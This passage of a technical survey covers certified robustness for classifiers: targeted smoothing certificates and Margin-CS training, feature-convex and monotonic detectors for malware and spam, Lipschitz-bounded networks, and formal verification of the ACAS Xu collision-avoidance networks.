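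Xin and colleagues prove that, for any correctly classified image, the pairwise radius is at least as large as the groupwise one, which is at least as large as the standard one. All three formulas start from the correct class's share and subtract a term that grows with the largest share among the wrong classes they cover. Covering fewer wrong classes cannot increase that largest share, so it cannot shrink the radius. When the most likely wrong class is itself a costly mistake, the groupwise radius equals the standard one, so narrowing the certificate to the group of costly mistakes gains nothing for that image.

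Xin and colleagues count the radius as zero if the smoothed classifier gets the unaltered image wrong, even if the wrong answer is harmless. For example, a malignant tumour labelled borderline counts as zero, although the targeted guarantee defined earlier would allow that answer. Their scores may therefore understate how often the guarantee rules out severe mistakes.

### Counting a finite number of votes

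Nobody can compute the true vote shares, because that would take infinitely many noisy copies. The algorithm estimates them and allows for bad luck:

1. Run the network on a small batch of noisy copies and take the most frequent answer as the candidate.
2. Run it on a larger, fresh batch and count the votes for every class.
3. Compute a standard radius. Replace the candidate's observed share with a lower bound that holds with confidence 1 − α, and assume that every other vote goes to a single rival.
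4. Compute a targeted radius. Spend half of the error allowance α on a lower bound for the candidate, divide the other half equally among upper bounds for the costly answers, and use the highest of these upper bounds as p_B.
5. Report the larger radius, or abstain if neither is above zero.

The crude assumption in step 3 treats the rival's share in the example as 0.40, which reduces the radius from 0.19 to 0.13 even before any allowance for sampling error. Step 4 allows for sampling error twice but uses the votes that the costly answer received. With α at 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 copies that split as in the example would certify a targeted radius of about 0.47, and a batch of 10,000 would certify about 0.54.

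Part of the improvement over the usual procedure thus comes from better counting rather than narrowing. Xin and colleagues checked a case where all nine wrong answers were costly, which made the two true radii identical. The estimate from step 3 was still larger, but only for 22.1% of the images.

The proof also doesn't fully support the stated confidence. It shows that each radius alone is valid with confidence 1 − α, but the larger of the two can be invalid if either estimate is wrong, which can happen with probability up to 1.5α. A user can correct for this by choosing a smaller α.

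### Training for the costly mistakes

The certificate works on any network, but Xin and colleagues also train networks to score well on it. Their method, Margin-CS, adds two penalties to the ordinary loss on noisy images. One applies to ordinary images, and the other to *sensitive* images, those for which some mistake carries a cost. Both penalties use the same function of the radius r:

M(r; γ) = γ − r if r lies between 0 and γ, and 0 otherwise.

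Training increases an image's radius until it reaches a threshold, γ, and then stops pushing it further. Images with a negative radius, which the vote misclassifies, are trained only with the ordinary loss. The threshold is 16 for sensitive images and 4 for the rest, and the method multiplies the penalty for sensitive images by the entry in the cost matrix. Vote counts change in whole steps, which gives training no gradient to follow, so the method replaces them with the average probability the network assigns to each class.

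The weight on these penalties determines how much accuracy the network loses. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with cats as the sensitive class, raising the weights from 1 to 6 increased the certified share of cats from 22% to 81%, while overall accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. Xin and colleagues chose a weight of 3, which roughly preserved accuracy.

### How much comes from the certificate and how much from training

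In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, the noise and the required radius were both 0.5. The table shows the percentage of cat images that were correctly classified and certified at that radius, depending on which answers counted as costly.

| Training method | Overall accuracy | All nine wrong answers costly | Only bird, deer and dog costly | Only dog costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 65.4% | 22.3% | 33.6% | 50.4% |
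| Best result from three methods for uniform robustness | 65.7–65.9% | 27.3% | 45.2% | 58.0% |
| Adversarial training with extra weight on cats | 66.1% | 53.5% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
| Margin-CS | 67.3–67.5% | 54.8% | 80.4% | 92.4% |

The network trained only on noisy images did not depend on the cost matrix, so the differences along its row come from the certificate. Ruling out one wrong answer instead of nine raised the certified share by 28 percentage points, with no retraining. In the last column, Margin-CS added another 42 points. In the column where every wrong answer is costly, the certificate can't be narrowed, so the whole gain comes from training. Giving cats more weight in adversarial training came within 1.3 points of Margin-CS, so most of that gain doesn't require the new loss.

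Some of the training gain comes from assigning more images to the class whose misclassification is penalized. Xin and colleagues compared Margin-CS with MACER, a method that enlarges the radius for all classes alike. The classifier got 40.1% of unaltered cat images wrong with MACER and 11.1% with Margin-CS. But the share of dog images that it labelled "cat" rose from 13.6% to 44.3%, and total errors on dogs rose from 31.0% to 53.5%. The cost matrix did not penalize mistakes about dogs, so training made the network more likely to answer "cat". This is a mild version of labelling every scan malignant, and it does not show in the overall accuracy figure.

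On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten easily distinguished classes, the certificate contributed more than training did. With training on noisy images only, the certified share of gas pumps, the sensitive class, was 64.6% against all wrong answers and 88.5% against "church" alone. Margin-CS raised the share against "church" to 94.7%. The method also runs on the full ImageNet set with its thousand classes, where it certified 84% of street signs against all wrong answers. The best uniform method certified 70%, but its overall accuracy was higher, at 57.1% compared with 53.4% for Margin-CS.

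Xin and colleagues also compared their method, Margin-CS, with that of Zhang and Evans, at a radius of 0.25 and with "cat read as dog" as the only costly mistake. The certified shares were almost the same, 93.5% and 92.4%, but overall accuracy was 80.9% for Margin-CS and 61.2% for the older method. The older method could not handle the larger images.

### Skin lesions

The most realistic test used HAM10k, a collection of 10,015 photographs of pigmented skin lesions. The task was to label each lesion benign or malignant, and a missed malignant lesion counted ten times as much as a false alarm. With only two classes, the targeted radius is the same as the standard radius, so any improvement must come from training.

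| Training method | Accuracy | Malignant lesions recognised, no attack | Malignant lesions certified at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 82.9% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| SmoothMix (uniform) | 83.1% | 0.8% | 0.79% |
| MACER (uniform) | 82.7% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| Margin-CS | 83.2% | 41.3% | 34.4% |

Margin-CS has the best result in every column, but it still certifies only about a third of the malignant lesions, mainly because the smoothed classifier misses 58.7% of them even without an attack. It certifies about 83% of the malignant lesions it recognises, compared with 84% for MACER. Its advantage therefore comes entirely from recognising more malignant lesions.

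Accuracy is a poor guide here because most of the lesions are benign. SmoothMix recognised fewer than one in a hundred malignant lesions, yet its accuracy was still 83.1%. Xin and colleagues chose their settings to keep overall accuracy close to that of the uniform methods. About half of the lesions that Margin-CS labelled malignant were malignant. A clinic would probably accept many more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, and a network tuned that way should certify more of the malignant lesions.

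### Limits on the radius and the price of voting

The advantage of Margin-CS over the other methods was clearest for radii up to 1 and had faded by about 1.5. Beyond that, every method failed, partly because with noise of 0.5 and α at 0.1%, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies certifies a radius of only about 1.6. A cost matrix cannot raise this limit, because an answer that receives no votes might still have a true share slightly above zero. More noise would raise it, but noisier images are harder to classify.

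Collecting the votes also takes a lot of computation, typically 2,000 runs of the network per input according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026). The original method has to sample because no formula gives a neural network's vote shares directly, as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) explains. That paper develops a faster approximation, and *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the shares.

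Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a test that needs little computation, such as whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of ordinary inputs, so that on average at most a fraction α of future inputs pass the test even though an attack has changed the answer. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14 and with α at 5%, this cut the certification step from 1,950 runs of the network to one, although choosing the answer by vote still took another 50 runs. 56.11% of the images passed the test, compared with 70.06% for full smoothing.

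This saving has a serious drawback for a targeted guarantee because the bound is an average over all inputs and, as Zargarbashi and colleagues note, is not guaranteed for any particular class. If one scan in a hundred is malignant, the test could approve a wrong answer on every malignant scan and stay within a 5% allowance. A designer who cares about one rare class would need a separate bound for it, which requires a sample from that class.

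Other recent papers also narrow what a certificate covers. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many training labels an attacker would have to flip to change an answer to one specific class. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) does something similar for text, with a predefined set of harmful outputs. For yes-or-no classifiers, *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) shows that lowering the vote share needed for a "yes" enlarges the certified radius.

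*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) narrows the focus differently, by improving certified accuracy for the class where it is lowest. This needs no cost matrix, but mistakes on that class may not be the most harmful.

### Does a norm-ball certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think that certificates may so far offer "more security theater than actual security". A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is right, so if an attacker moves a malignant scan far enough into the "benign" region, the wrong answer is certified too. They add that attackers can use published radii to work out where to search, and that organisations which trust the word "guarantee" may neglect their other defences.

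Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defended these certificates in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* They regard resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, not as full protection. They also see no exact alternative, because nobody can write down what makes two images look the same to a person, and if a second network judges the similarity, an attacker can fool both networks at once. A norm ball is at least well defined, and a proof that covers it ends the cycle of new attacks and defences within it.

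Mangal and colleagues also prove a result that seems to contradict the example of the certified wrong answer. If a system answers only when it can certify a radius of ε around the input it receives, then no input it answers is an adversarial example. The proof assumes that the attacker moved the original input by at most ε. The original therefore lies inside the certified ball and receives the same answer, so the attack did not change the answer.

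Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers known to be limited in that way. Their example needs an attacker who goes further, or a network that was already wrong about the original. The two groups therefore agree on the mathematics but disagree about how much protection a small ball offers in practice.

The arithmetic supports the critics on that question. Colour values usually run from 0 to 1, and researchers typically crop the lesion photographs to 299 by 299 pixels. At that size, an attacker can move a photograph by more than 0.5, without any person noticing, by changing just over 6% of its colour values by the smallest step that an 8-bit file can record. The standard attack on CIFAR-10, which may shift every value by 8 steps out of 255, can cover a distance of 1.74, beyond the range where Margin-CS showed any advantage. The misleading word that Güler and colleagues printed in the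 corner of lesion photographs moves them further still, since changing a single colour value by more than half its range is enough to leave the ball.

A cost matrix enlarges the certified ball for the mistakes that matter, threefold in the worked example, which partly addresses the complaint that such balls are too small. It doesn't protect against attackers who crop, rotate or write on the image.

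It could also simplify the check that Mangal and colleagues propose. Xin and colleagues computed their radii for test images whose true class they knew, and a hospital doesn't know the true class of a new scan. But if the system's answer is "malignant" or "borderline", it has not made the forbidden mistake and needs no certificate. If the answer is "benign", the system needs to certify only that "benign" stays ahead of "malignant" everywhere within ε of the scan it received. The unaltered scan would then not have been classified as malignant either. Most scans are benign, however, so the system would still need a full vote on most of them, and Mangal and colleagues themselves think smoothing takes too much computation to run on inputs as they arrive.

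## How can a certificate protect only one sensitive class?

A spammer wants a filter to pass spam as ordinary mail and gains nothing if it blocks an ordinary message. Malware authors also want only false negatives, harmful items that a detector passes as harmless. In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) therefore ask for certificates only for one *sensitive class*, whose members the classifier must not miss, and only for ordinary accuracy on the other class.

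With only two classes, a cost matrix cannot enlarge the certified radius, but the guarantee can still be limited to one class. A spam filter, for example, can have a guarantee for spam but not for ordinary mail. Leaving out ordinary mail doesn't weaken the requirement for spam, and it lets designers use networks whose scores are predictable in only one direction.

### Detectors that ignore signs of innocence

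A simple way to get past a filter is to add harmless content. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) trained two spam filters that add up a weight for each word in a message. Appending the seven most innocent-looking words got every spam message past one filter, and four words were enough for the other. The researchers then retrained both filters without negative weights, so no word could lower the score and a spammer had to remove suspicious words instead of adding harmless ones. The retrained filters also caught less spam when nobody was attacking. The share caught fell from 99.3% to 82.0% on one collection of emails and from 99.9% to 94.0% on the other.

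The same constraint protected MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a program. Fleshman and colleagues appended an unused section to malicious files, which got 95.4% of them past the ordinary network but only 0.6% past the constrained one. Those few got through because the padding after the end of a short file slightly raised the constrained network's malware score, and the new section replaced some of that padding. Without an attack, the constrained network caught 88.8% of malware, compared with 97.2% for the ordinary one.

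Detectors like these are *monotonic*, meaning that raising any feature of the input never lowers the score. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector built on features that attackers can easily change in only one direction. For example, a malware author can import extra library functions but cannot easily remove those the program uses. The researchers kept eight of 13 feature categories and dropped those that attackers could change at will, such as the network addresses a program contacts. Their detector caught 62% of malware while flagging 1% of clean files. Its detection rate was about 13% below that of an unrestricted classifier.

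*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to logs of a program's behavior as it runs. New log lines can only raise the malware score, so later harmless behavior cannot reverse a detection.

Microsoft has used monotonic models in its Defender antivirus since late 2018. They detect less malware overall than its ordinary models, so it runs both. One monotonic model blocked malware that nothing else caught on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Incer and colleagues considered it difficult to get malware signed by a trusted authority, but Microsoft has seen attackers obtain genuine signing certificates by impersonating registered businesses. Its monotonic models ignore such certificates.

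Monotonicity gives no protection against deletions. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) compared monotonic models with networks trained to resist both insertions and deletions. The monotonic models had better proven accuracy against insertions, but the other networks were more robust against unrestricted attackers.

### Building a convex score

Pfrommer and colleagues wanted a certificate against any small change, including removals. In their *feature-convex network*, a fixed feature map φ turns the input x into a list of features, and a trained network g turns those features into a score. The classifier flags the input as sensitive if the score, g(φ(x)), is above zero.

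The feature map must be *Lipschitz* with a known constant K, so it never increases the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of K. The network g must be convex, so its graph can only curve upwards or run straight.

Non-negative weights keep g convex. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through ReLUs. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and applying a ReLU preserves convexity because the ReLU is convex and never decreases. A negative weight would turn a convex function into a concave one, so during training the researchers reset negative weights to zero in every layer after the first. The first layer's weights can have either sign because they act directly on the features, and a linear function is convex whatever the sign of its weights. Because these weights can be negative, adding content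 can lower the score, so the network is convex but not monotonic.

### Deriving the radius

A convex function never falls below a plane that touches its graph. If ∇g is the gradient of g at φ(x), the list of its slopes in each direction, then for every change d to the input:

g(φ(x + d)) ≥ g(φ(x)) + ∇g · (φ(x + d) − φ(x))

The last term is smallest when the features move straight down the slope. Its fall is at most the distance they move times the *dual norm* of the gradient, written ‖∇g‖\*, which is the steepest descent of the plane per unit of distance. Since the features move by at most K‖d‖, this gives:

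g(φ(x + d)) ≥ g(φ(x)) − K · ‖∇g‖\* · ‖d‖

The right-hand side stays above zero, and the input stays flagged, as long as ‖d‖ is smaller than:

r(x) = g(φ(x)) / (K · ‖∇g‖\*)

For example, if a spam message has a score of 3, the feature map has constant √2 and the gradient has norm 2, the radius is 3 / (2√2), or about 1.06. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Unlike randomized smoothing, it involves no sampling, so the certificate has no probability of error.

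The formula works for any of the usual distances. Under the ℓ2 norm, the dual norm of the gradient is its ordinary length. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the changes, it is the largest absolute value among the gradient's entries. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

### Why the other class gets nothing

If the classifier passes a message as ordinary, the message's score is zero or below. Certifying that answer would require an upper bound on how far the score can rise, but the tangent plane gives only a lower bound. For example, the convex functions z² − 1 and 100z² − 1 both have value −1 and slope zero at z = 0, but the first reaches zero at a distance of 1 and the second at 0.1. Other convex functions with the same value and slope rise even faster, so the value and slope alone cannot give a safe radius.

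The certificate is useful for testing a detector. Designers can compute it for known malware and state what share no attacker could disguise with a change below a given size. Malware that the detector misses without any disguise gets no certificate. When the detector is in use, nobody needs a certificate for a file it has just flagged, because it will block that file anyway.

Mangal and colleagues propose checking inputs as they arrive. For a malware detector, this check needs certificates for the files that the detector passes, since those may be disguised malware. Designers could get these certificates by swapping the two classes before training, but the formula would then cover "clean" verdicts instead of "malware" verdicts, so one network cannot supply certificates for both.

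### Setting the threshold

As with the malignant scans, adding a constant τ to every score enlarges the certified radii but causes more false alarms. In the example above, τ = 1 raises the score to 4 without changing the gradient, so the radius grows from 1.06 to 1.41. The radii can be made arbitrarily large by increasing τ, but the filter eventually flags every message.

Pfrommer and colleagues compared methods at the threshold where each was equally accurate on both classes. This prevents a method from scoring well by flagging everything, but a real filter would probably use a different threshold. Fleshman and colleagues note that security products usually favour a low false positive rate, which means a lower τ. With τ = −1, the radius in the example shrinks to 0.71, and some messages lose their certificates.

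### Results on four tasks

The four tests were to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s, one malware family from 24 others, shirts from T-shirts, and cats from dogs. The malware came from Malimg, a collection that represents each program as an image with one pixel per byte. Malimg contains no clean files, so the largest family stood in for them. The table gives the average time in seconds to certify one input.

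| Task | Feature-convex network | Smoothing with Gaussian noise | α,β-CROWN, a formal verifier | Cayley, a Lipschitz-bounded network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3s and 8s | 0.0016 | 2.16 | 6.09 | 0.0005 |
| Malimg | 0.0030 | 111.9 | 6.14 | Not run |
| Fashion-MNIST, shirts and T-shirts | 0.0018 | 2.41 | 6.43 | 0.0451 |
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | 0.0018 | 5.78 | 9.13 | 0.0441 |

The feature-convex network was about 1,300 to 38,000 times as fast as smoothing. The verifier's times are for checking a single radius on a smaller network, so they understate how much slower it is.

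Under ℓ1, the radii were at least as large as every other method's on all four tasks, and on Malimg they were about a hundred times as large as those from smoothing. Under ℓ2, they were generally slightly smaller than those from Gaussian smoothing. Under ℓ∞, a network designed for that distance did much better on the digits and clothes, though it was barely more accurate than guessing on cats and dogs. All the methods classified the digits and malware accurately.

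The dual norms explain this pattern. In a large image, no single pixel has much influence, so the largest entry of the gradient is small and the ℓ1 radius is large. The ℓ∞ radius depends on the sum of all the entries, and it shrinks as that sum grows with the number of pixels. Certifying only one class therefore enlarged the radii mainly under ℓ1, although on every task it was faster and gave guarantees that hold with certainty.

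On Malimg, an ℓ1 radius of r means that a flagged file stays flagged even if an attacker rewrites any r of its bytes. Pfrommer and colleagues doubt that this guarantee has immediate practical value, because reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes at once. Inserting even one byte near the start could also exceed the radius, because it shifts every later byte to a new pixel.

### What convexity costs

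Without a feature map, the inputs that the network classifies as ordinary must form a convex set, so if it classifies two images as ordinary, it must also classify every blend of them as ordinary. Such a network can certify a ring of sensitive points around a cluster of ordinary ones. It cannot certify a cluster of sensitive points inside a ring of ordinary ones, because any convex set that contains the ring also contains the cluster.

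For cats and dogs, the researchers therefore gave the network both x − μ and |x − μ|, where μ is the average colour in the dataset. If the cluster is centred at μ, the sum of the absolute values is small inside it and large in the ring, so the network can separate the two whichever one is the sensitive class. Taking absolute values never increases the distance between two inputs, so including both sets of values at most doubles the squared distance, which makes K equal to √2. The map improved accuracy, but the certified radii were generally larger without it.

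With neither this map nor altered copies of the training images, the network correctly classified only 57.3% of new cat and dog photographs, where guessing would give 50%, and only 73.4% of its training images. In principle, a convex network could classify every training image correctly. Pfrommer and colleagues tried to rebuild each cat image as a blend of all 5,000 dog images, and each dog image as a blend of all the cat images, and failed every time, so a convex set can separate the two classes. They pose training such a network as an open problem.

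Fitting the training images might not help much, since it does not imply success on new ones, as Pfrommer (2023) acknowledges in *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks*, a shorter article on the work. The paper proves that a convex set can almost always separate random points if they have enough dimensions. But for 10,000 images with 3,072 colour values each, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of separation is practically zero, so it does not explain why the cats and dogs are separable.

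### More than two classes

The simplest extension uses two classifiers in sequence. A feature-convex network first separates the sensitive class from everything else, and any ordinary classifier then sorts the rest. The second classifier can instead sort the inputs that the first one flags. On Malimg, Pfrommer and colleagues certified all 24 malware families against the stand-in for clean files, then used an ordinary network to identify the family, with 96.5% overall accuracy. If the second network confuses two families, the guarantee still holds because the file stays flagged.

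A single network can also produce all the scores if the sensitive class has a convex score and every other class has a concave one, which curves downwards. The sensitive score minus any other is then convex, so the formula gives a radius for each comparison, and the smallest radius certifies the answer. If only one wrong answer is dangerous, such as "benign" for a malignant scan, the designers could use that comparison alone. They would then need a convex score for "malignant", a concave one for "benign" and no constraint on "borderline".

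### Lipschitz-bounded networks in 2026

Another way to avoid sampling is to limit the sensitivity of the whole network. The network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so if no layer increases distances, the network doesn't either. A single forward pass is then enough to compute a radius for every class from the leads between scores, as in the worked example with the malignant scan.

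A Lipschitz certificate must use the steepest slope the network could have anywhere, whereas the convex formula uses the slope at the input. If the spam score above had a gradient of norm 2 at the message but 10 elsewhere, a Lipschitz bound would give a radius of 3 / (10√2), or 0.21, instead of 1.06. However, the Lipschitz bound would also cover ordinary mail.

Designers usually build these networks from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs and so preserve distances exactly. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal: penalise departures from orthogonality during training, compute each matrix from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result, or use a training step that moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the third method and reduces the computation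 it needs enough to train networks with one to two billion parameters, whereas earlier networks certified on ImageNet had fewer than 100 million.

With extra synthetic training images, a LipNeXt network classified 92.7% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly and certified 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42. On ImageNet, the largest version reached 57.0% accuracy and certified 41.2% at 0.14, compared with 40.7% for the best earlier network. A version trained for a radius of 1 certified 22.4%, up from 14.2%, but its accuracy was only 41.0%. Doubling the network from one to two billion parameters raised the certified shares by only about one percentage point.

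Newer Lipschitz-bounded networks are stronger competitors than the one Pfrommer and colleagues tested. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, a Cayley network certified 61.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs at a radius of 0.14, and LipNeXt certified 73.2% without extra training images. The feature-convex network's advantage over Lipschitz-bounded networks may therefore have shrunk since 2023. However, the newer figures average over all classes, so they don't show how the two approaches compare on one sensitive class.

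Lipschitz certificates also depend on a correct constant. Brau and colleagues describe a program that certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for more images than the program had left uncertified. Programs often estimate a layer's constant with a method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the constant and makes the certified radius too large. Feature-convex networks avoid this error because designers can work out K by hand, but computers still round the networks' arithmetic.

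Neither approach extends easily to the transformers used in current language models. Their attention layers multiply the input by itself, so their sensitivity is unbounded. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of image networks.

### Later certificates for malware

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) argues that limiting the size of a change makes little sense for malware, because the file only has to work and nobody looks at it. The paper instead lists the transformations that attackers can use and requires that no sequence of them, however long, turns a "malicious" verdict into "benign". A monotonic detector meets this requirement if every transformation can only raise its input features.

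They also prove that every detector with this property is equivalent to a monotonic detector on suitable features. The proof doesn't help designers find those features, because the detector's own output would count as such a feature.

Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features that are hard to lower, such as the number of imported functions, and ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files. They measured detection as the probability that a detector scores a random malicious file above a random clean one. On these features, a monotonic network reached 69.0%, about 21 percentage points below an ordinary network's 89.9%. The attacks fooled neither network, so the monotonic network's proof of robustness added no protection in this test. However, the proof also covers attacks that nobody has tried, as long as the list of transformations is complete.

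A monotonic network on a standard set of several thousand features reached 87.4%, but attacks succeeded against 28.5% of the files. Many of those features are proportions, such as how often a byte occurs, and attackers can lower a proportion by adding other bytes.

To keep more of the useful features, Gimenez and colleagues trained a network to combine them. For example, if attackers can swap one Windows function for an equivalent one, the count of either function can fall, but the sum of the two counts stays the same. This network reached 93.0% and resisted attacks on 96.0% of the files. However, it has no certificate, because it learned what attackers can do from 1,033 examples, which may not include every possible transformation.

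## How hard is it to prove that a network never does one dangerous thing?

Most of the certificates described so far cover a small ball around one input, and several need a special network design. A verifier can also try to prove that an ordinary network never gives a particular dangerous answer across a whole region of inputs. The standard test case is a set of small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

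### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. The table's size raised concerns about fitting it in the memory of certified aircraft hardware, so they explored neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked an early prototype of these networks.

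Each network receives five numbers:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, as an angle from the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second

The network returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, and the system chooses between them according to its previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers.

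Earlier certification work ran 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the inputs vary continuously, so no number of simulations can rule out a fault between the tested points. A proof can rule one out, and because the network has only five inputs, a whole dangerous situation is easy to describe exactly.

### One safety property as inequalities

One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. They defined the situation by these limits, with angles in radians:

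- 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
- ψ ≥ 3.10, where π would be exactly head-on
- v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960

If y stands for a score, a counterexample is an input within these limits for which

y_clear ≤ y_weak left, y_clear ≤ y_weak right, y_clear ≤ y_strong left and y_clear ≤ y_strong right.

This is a targeted guarantee in the sense defined earlier. The set S is the box of inputs, and B(x) contains only the advisory "clear of conflict". Any turn satisfies the guarantee, even one in the wrong direction.

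The property is exact but covers very little of what "avoid collisions" means. At these speeds the aircraft are less than a second from meeting, which is too late for a turn of 3 degrees per second to help much.

### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

Everything in this question is linear except the ReLUs, and each ReLU is linear on either side of zero. It is *active* if its input is positive and *inactive* if it is negative. Fixing the state of all 300 units would turn the question into a set of linear inequalities, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm, solves quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of states.

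Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, puts off choosing these states for as long as it can:

1. Give every ReLU two variables, one for the value going in and one for the value coming out, and ignore the rule that connects them.
2. Use the simplex method to find values that satisfy all the linear equations and inequalities.
3. Look for a unit whose two values break the ReLU rule, such as 0 going in and 0.5 coming out. Change one of them to fit. This may upset an inequality elsewhere, so return to step 2.
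4. If the same unit has needed five repairs, split the problem into a branch where the unit is active and a branch where it is inactive, and search both.

If all the rules hold at once, the values describe a real input, and the program has found a counterexample. If every branch ends in contradictory inequalities, no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

The program also keeps narrowing the range that each value can take. Once the range of a unit's input is entirely positive, the unit must be active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to fix the state of all the others.

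### Running times in 2017

The table shows seven of the ten properties. The times are totals over the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear" score stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
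| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | All proved | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder far away: always "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": only "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

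Across all ten properties, Reluplex settled 166 of 171 questions in about ten days of computing. This was a large advance over general-purpose solvers. On eight simpler questions about the same networks, with a limit of four hours each, the best of five such solvers settled three, while Reluplex settled all eight, each within 93 seconds.

The counterexample in the last row exposed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had also revealed this disagreement, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining. The 35 counterexamples in the second row were acceptable behaviour that the specification wrongly ruled out. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is far away.

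### What verifiers can handle now

Verification researchers have held an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with at most 116 seconds for each. They proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47. The 186 questions include those that Reluplex could not finish. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three programs did the same a year later.

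α,β-CROWN won in both years. It uses graphics processors to compute linear upper and lower limits for the units, layer by layer, and splits the problem when those limits are too loose. Vibecheck finished a close second in 2026. Two researchers created it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

The next table gives the best program's result on five of the competition's tasks. A question counts as settled if the program found either a proof or a counterexample.

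| Task | Year | Inputs that can vary | Network parameters | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 2026 | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety of control systems in every possible state | 2026 | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence classification | 2025 | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 2025 | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| Image networks, CIFAR-100 | 2026 | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |

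The last two rows understate what the programs can do on typical images, because the designers of those tasks left out questions that a quick method could already answer with a proof. Even so, programs still have difficulty with proofs about small changes to single images, whereas they can now cover an entire region of inputs when only a handful of numbers vary. The number of parameters matters less than one might expect. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about an image network with 138 million parameters, though some of these allowed changes to only one pixel.

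The sentence task is close to a targeted guarantee for a filter. It requires a network to recognise every rewording of certain sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 sentences and found counterexamples for the other 647. But a separate language network first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proofs cover only the smallest box containing the numbers for the rewordings the designers had generated. A new rewording may fall outside that box, and no proof covers the language network itself.

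### Why a single forbidden answer is still hard

As with the ten-class photographs, forbidding a single advisory reduces the number of comparisons a verifier must make, but each comparison still involves all 300 ReLUs.

The 2017 results fit this. The property that took the most time in total concerned a single score. Reluplex could not verify that a network never gives either of two advisories for almost every possible position of the intruder, but it proved in 5.4 hours that one network always advises "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. These properties involve different networks, so the comparison is rough. A test of ordinary robustness around a fixed input gives a cleaner comparison. Proving that no change of up to 0.01 altered the advisory took 6 seconds, while proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours.

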